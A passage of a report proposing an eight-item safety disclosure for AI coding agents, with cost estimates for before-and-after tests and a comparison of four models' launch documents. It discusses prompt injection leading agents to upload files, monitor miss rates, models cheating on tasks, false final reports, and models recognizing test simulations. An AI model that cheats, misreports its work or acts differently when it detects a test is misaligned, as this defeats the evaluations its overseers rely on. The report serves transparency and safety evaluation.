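Coding-tool companies are unlikely to publish system cards as long as Anthropic's, and the law mostly doesn't require them to. A more realistic goal is a document of two or three pages that would change what customers do with an agent. It could omit much of the information covered by the ten questions and still be much better than a launch post. Eight items seem to be enough, and most would take little work to produce.

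### When a disclosure is worth having

Information about a model is useful to someone only if at least one possible answer would lead them to act differently. Each item therefore has to pass a test with three parts:

1. Which decision by a buyer, researcher or regulator could it change?
2. What would it cost the company?
3. Can an outsider check it?

Decision theory has a measure for the first part, called the value of information:

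*V* = E[maxₐ *U*(*a*, *s*)] − maxₐ E[*U*(*a*, *s*)]

Here *a* is an action, *s* is the truth about the agent, *U* is the resulting benefit, and E is an average over the possible values of *s*. The first term is the expected benefit for someone who learns *s* before acting, and the second is the expected benefit for someone who acts without knowing it.

Suppose a bank would save $300,000 a year by letting its coding agent browse the web. Planted instructions would cost it an average of $100,000 a year if the agent resists them well and $900,000 if it doesn't, and the bank thinks the two cases are equally likely. Without a test result, the bank expects to lose $200,000 a year by allowing browsing, so it turns browsing off and gains nothing. With a reliable result, it allows browsing only if the agent resists well, which gives it a 50% chance of gaining $200,000. The result is therefore worth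 $100,000 a year to the bank. It would be worth nothing if the bank's rules banned browsing anyway.

A figure that nobody can check is less useful to the bank, because the company may have chosen a test on which its model does well.

### Short formats that already exist

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a page or two on what a model is for, what data went into it, how well it performs and where it shouldn't be used. They also wanted developers to report results by group, because a good average can hide a group for which the model works badly. One of their sample cards gives a smile detector's errors separately by age and gender. For a coding agent, the useful groups would be harnesses, effort levels and kinds of task. But the format was designed for models that label or score things, and it has no section on what an agent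 may delete or who approves its commands.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) offers companies that sign it a form for easily compiling the documentation that the AI Act requires. The form has a field for the name of any model that the company modified and a checkbox for user data. Both would interest Cursor's customers, but they have no right to see the completed form, and it doesn't cover how often an agent misbehaves.

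The code's safety chapter, which the European Commission describes as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, has a useful idea for companies that release often. A company can do less testing if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already had a full assessment. Among other conditions, the new model must not score higher on quick tests of the relevant capabilities, and the company must know the earlier model well.

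That rule is sensible for small updates, but the models in this report would often fail it. SWE-2.1 scored more than twice as high as SWE-2 on ExploitBench, and a company that downloads a base model may know little about how the developer tested it.

Formats for agents are newer. The 2025 AI Agent Index is one, though outside researchers fill it in. Google's "agent card", also from 2025, is a small file that other software uses to connect to an agent. It lists the agent's skills, address and login method but has no field for failure rates.

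The most useful precedents may be parts of longer documents. OpenAI covered GPT-5-Codex in seven pages by relying on the full card for GPT-5. The part of a long card that the bank needs most is the section on agentic safety, which also takes up about seven pages in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, according to its contents list. That section covers malicious use of coding agents and four tests of prompt injection.

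### Eight items and what they would change

The costs below are rough estimates.

| Item | A decision it could change | Cost to the company | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model and version | Whether a government contractor may use it | One line | Sometimes, from technical traces |
| Kinds of training data, including user sessions | Whether to opt out of data collection | A paragraph | Rarely, but regulators can |
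| Same safety tests on base and released model | Which actions to allow | Mostly staff time, worked out below | Yes for an open base, partly for the product |
| Benchmark protocol with sample tasks | Which model to buy | A page and ten tasks | Yes, for the samples |
| Known failures with rates | Which work to check by hand | Time to count cases | Partly, by repeating a test |
| Default permissions and monitoring | Which settings to change first | A page | Mostly, by installing the product |
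| Log of model changes | When to repeat a test | Little, once automated | Partly |
| What the company didn't test | What to test in-house | An hour or two | Hardly |

**Base model and version.** The company should also disclose when it sends requests to a different model. Anthropic reroutes some cybersecurity requests to an older model, and SpaceXAI labels Fable 5's scores "with fallback" in its Grok 4.5 card. In the same card, SpaceXAI promises that it will never "silently downgrade intelligence" or fall back to other models. Every company could say in one sentence whether it makes the same promise.

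**Training data.** The bank mainly needs to know whether the company trains on customers' code, whether it trains on their conversations with the agent, and how to opt out. A full list of datasets would be expensive to compile and would help competitors. Cursor already says on its product page that it uses real user interactions as reward signals for Composer. Outsiders can't easily verify such statements, but a company that lies risks lawsuits from its customers.

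The Grok 4.5 card shows how much a benchmark's protocol can matter. Grok 4.5 beat Opus 4.8 by 62.0% to 55.8% on version 1.0 of a coding test called DeepSWE, but lost by 53.0% to 59.0% on version 1.1. Version 1.0 ran each model in its developer's own harness, while version 1.1 used mini-swe-agent, a simple public harness. The tasks may have changed as well, so the harness may not explain the whole difference.

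Cognition's scores can also shift without an obvious cause. The company reported that SWE-2 scored 56.3% on the SWE-Atlas QA test in its post of 4 November 2026, and 63.7% in its post of 24 November. It may have changed the model, the harness or the test. A reader needs the protocol for both runs to find out.

A good protocol can be short. Baronio and colleagues described theirs for the SWE-1.6 preview in about a paragraph. They said they had tried Anthropic's newest models in three harnesses and kept the best result. They also disclosed that they couldn't quite reproduce OpenAI's score for GPT-5.3-Codex, getting 54.0% at best, and that they used OpenAI's higher figure.

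Sample tasks let outsiders check the grading. The cloud data company Snowflake audited three public sets of training tasks for coding agents, and Snowflake's *Arctic-SWE* reports that nearly a third of the tasks accept a wrong patch. Private benchmarks may be better. If a third of a benchmark's tasks were faulty, ten random samples would include at least one faulty task with probability

1 − (2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.98

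With only two samples, the probability is about 0.56. The samples have to be random, because a company that picks its ten best tasks proves very little.

The two examples of cheating in Cursor's launch post for Composer 2.5 would be much more useful if the post also included how often the model cheated. Cursor could have used its monitoring tools to get a rough count, and had people reread a sample to estimate how much cheating the tools missed.

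**Default permissions and monitoring.** The company should list what the agent can do without asking, what it can do after one approval, and which actions a monitor checks. This is the easiest item to verify, because a customer can test the permissions in an afternoon, and it is probably the most useful on the first day. The company should also publish the monitor's miss rate, which is harder to measure from outside.

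The change log has to cover the harness too. SpaceXAI ran one of the Grok 4.5 card's command-line tests in Grok Build, its terminal agent. According to Engadget, Grok Build has used Cursor's software to coordinate agents since 30 November 2026, while keeping its own interface. A July result labeled "Grok Build" may therefore not describe the current product. For a model that changes several times a day, the company could automatically list each checkpoint's name and date, and add a note whenever it repeats the safety tests.

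**Untested risks.** A sentence such as "We haven't measured how often the agent follows planted instructions" would save the bank a long search. A company that ran a test and disliked the result could leave that risk off the list, so the list should also include tests the company ran but didn't publish, with or without their results.

### What a before-and-after test would cost

The third item requires the most new work, but it is the best way to find out whether further training made the model less safe. Experiments on post-training show that this can happen by accident.

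Cognition already makes this kind of comparison for coding. The Cognition launch post for SWE-2 has a table with the base model, Kimi K3, alongside SWE-2:

| Test | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 73.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% |

A row for planted instructions would fit in the same table. Cognition added a row for hacking to the table for SWE-2 Flash. That table also included SWE-2's ExploitBench score and came out 20 days before Cognition published fuller hacking results for SWE-2.

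The number of trials needed depends on what the company wants to learn. If it wants to show that a failure is rare, 300 independent trials with no failures are a reasonable start. That result would put the failure rate on such tests below about 1% with 95% confidence, by the 3/*n* rule applied earlier to Grok 4.5's refusals.

Detecting a change between the base model and the released model takes more trials. If the base model obeys planted instructions 5% of the time and the released model 10%, the company needs about 430 trials per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the formula used earlier to compare Kimi K2.5 with Composer 2.5. If the rates were 0.5% and 1%, it would need about 4,700 trials per model.

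Computing would be a small part of the cost of these tests. Composer 2.5 cost $0.68 per task on CursorBench 4.0. At that price, a test with 860 trials would cost about $585, and four tests of that size, covering planted instructions, destructive actions, cheating and false final reports, would cost about $2,300.

Writing the scenarios costs much more. Suppose the company writes 108 scenarios for each test. FrontierCode's maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task. If a safety scenario takes a tenth as long, about four hours, and an hour of work costs $150, each test costs about $65,000 to write and all four cost about $260,000. The company can reuse most of the scenarios for its next model.

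Repeated runs of one scenario also provide less information than the same number of different scenarios. With *m* runs per scenario and a correlation ρ between them, *n* runs are worth only about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 432 runs in groups of four with a correlation of 0.5, that is about 173. Giving both models the same scenarios makes up for some of this loss, because scenarios that are hard for one are often hard for the other.

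Both models also need the same harness, including the code that interprets their tool calls. Snowflake fed 13 deliberately malformed tool calls through four public training frameworks and found that most still ran. A harness that accepts malformed calls could carry out a dangerous command that a stricter one would reject.

Even in the same harness, the base model could look safer because it is less competent. If it tries to follow a planted instruction to upload a file but gets the command wrong, the upload fails. The company should count attempts as well as successes and report how often each model completes its ordinary task.

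For hacking tests, the time limit matters too. Cognition found that SWE-2.1 kept capturing more flags on ExploitGym over several hours, with each doubling of the time adding about the same number. It also found that each doubling added many more flags for SWE-2.1 than for the base model. The gap between them therefore tends to grow with time, and a half-hour test could miss much of what training added.

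Composer can recognize a simulation, as Federico Cassano described in the Sequoia Capital interview, and this could also skew the comparison. Composer has spent far more time in Cursor's simulations than Kimi K2.5 has, so it may be better at recognizing them. Cursor could reduce this effect by building scenarios from copies of real sessions, with permission, and by checking the model's output for mentions of being in a test.

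### Four models against the eight items

The Composer 2 entries are based on its launch post, its technical report and the post on real-time RL. The Composer 2.5 entries are based on its launch post and product page. The SWE-2 entries are based on the introduction, results and behavior sections of its launch post, and the Grok 4.5 entries on both versions of its card. "None found" means the search found nothing in these sources as of 4 December 2026. The search did not cover product documentation, company changelogs, or trust and legal pages, which could fill some of the gaps, especially on permissions and changes.

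| Item | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 | SWE-2 | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model and version | Base named after launch; model can change | Base named; model changes often | Base and effort levels named | SpaceXAI's own pretraining; final checkpoint tested |
| Training data and user sessions | Mostly code; live sessions described in a separate post | Synthetic tasks; live sessions on product page | More environments; nothing found on sessions | Broad categories; Cursor data in a footnote |
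| Same safety tests before and after | Coding tests only | None found | Coding tests only | None found |
| Protocol and sample tasks | Detailed protocol; two samples; no task count | Same benchmark, later version | Task and run counts; no samples found | Harness or tester named for some tests; no samples |
| Failures with rates | Two examples, no rates | Two examples, no rates | None found | Rates for false reports and jailbreaks |
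| Permissions and monitoring | Training machines only | None found | None found | Safeguards listed; unclear which apply in Cursor |
| Log of changes | None found | None found | None found | Card revised with no list of changes |
| What wasn't tested | None found | None found | None found | None found |

Of the four, Grok 4.5 has the best disclosure of failure rates. It has no outside base model, but SpaceXAI could have compared its safety with that of Grok 4.3, which appears in some of the company's capability charts. None of the four includes a list of untested risks, although that is one of the easiest items to provide.

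### Objections

A company might fairly worry that the document would reveal trade secrets about its training data and benchmark tasks. But the document doesn't need the proportions of the training mix, and the company can write sample tasks that contain no private code. Cursor and Cognition have already published their reward formulas and much of their training methods, which are surely more useful to a competitor than the rate at which Composer deletes files. Publishing a failure rate could embarrass a company, but it wouldn't reveal a trade secret. A company can reasonably withhold the text of a working attack until it has a fix.

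Cost is a better objection for small firms. Cursor could easily pay $260,000, but a startup with three employees probably couldn't. The startup could still disclose its base model, default permissions and list of untested risks in a day. For the rest, a government institute or a nonprofit could write one set of scenarios for everybody, and each company would pay only for the runs. Companies would eventually train on a public set, whether or not they meant to, so the organization would have to keep some scenarios secret and run those itself.

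Companies also tend to treat short forms as a formality. Weixin Liang and colleagues analyzed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found in 2024 that developers were least likely to fill in the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact. A coding-tool company could fill in all eight items and still test its model with attacks so weak that any model would resist them.

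The before-and-after test provides some protection against this, because readers can suspect that the test was too easy if the base model also scores perfectly. But it doesn't help if the company tries twenty tests and publishes only the one on which its model improved most. To prevent that, the company would have to commit to the tests before seeing the results, and ideally several companies would use the same ones.

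The hardest objection to answer is that controls in the harness matter more than the model. Every model will sometimes obey a planted instruction, so a security team should assume the worst and limit what the agent can reach. On this view, the company should publish the agent's permissions rather than its failure rates.

The first half of that advice is right, and it is why permissions are on the list. But the risk still depends on both parts. For each attack that reaches the agent,

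P(damage) = P(model obeys) × P(harness lets the action through, given that the model obeys)

If the harness stops 95% of bad actions and the model follows 5% of attacks, one attack in 400 does damage. If further training raises the model's rate to 10%, that doubles to one in 200 with the same harness. The two parts can also affect each other. SWE-1.6 requested approval so often that users had good reason to stop reading the requests, which weakened a control that seemed adequate as designed.

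A bank that runs the agent in a sealed container, with no access to the network or passwords, has less reason to worry about the model's failure rate. But an agent that installs software or deploys code needs some of that access, and the harness can't always distinguish an upload the user wanted from one an attacker requested.
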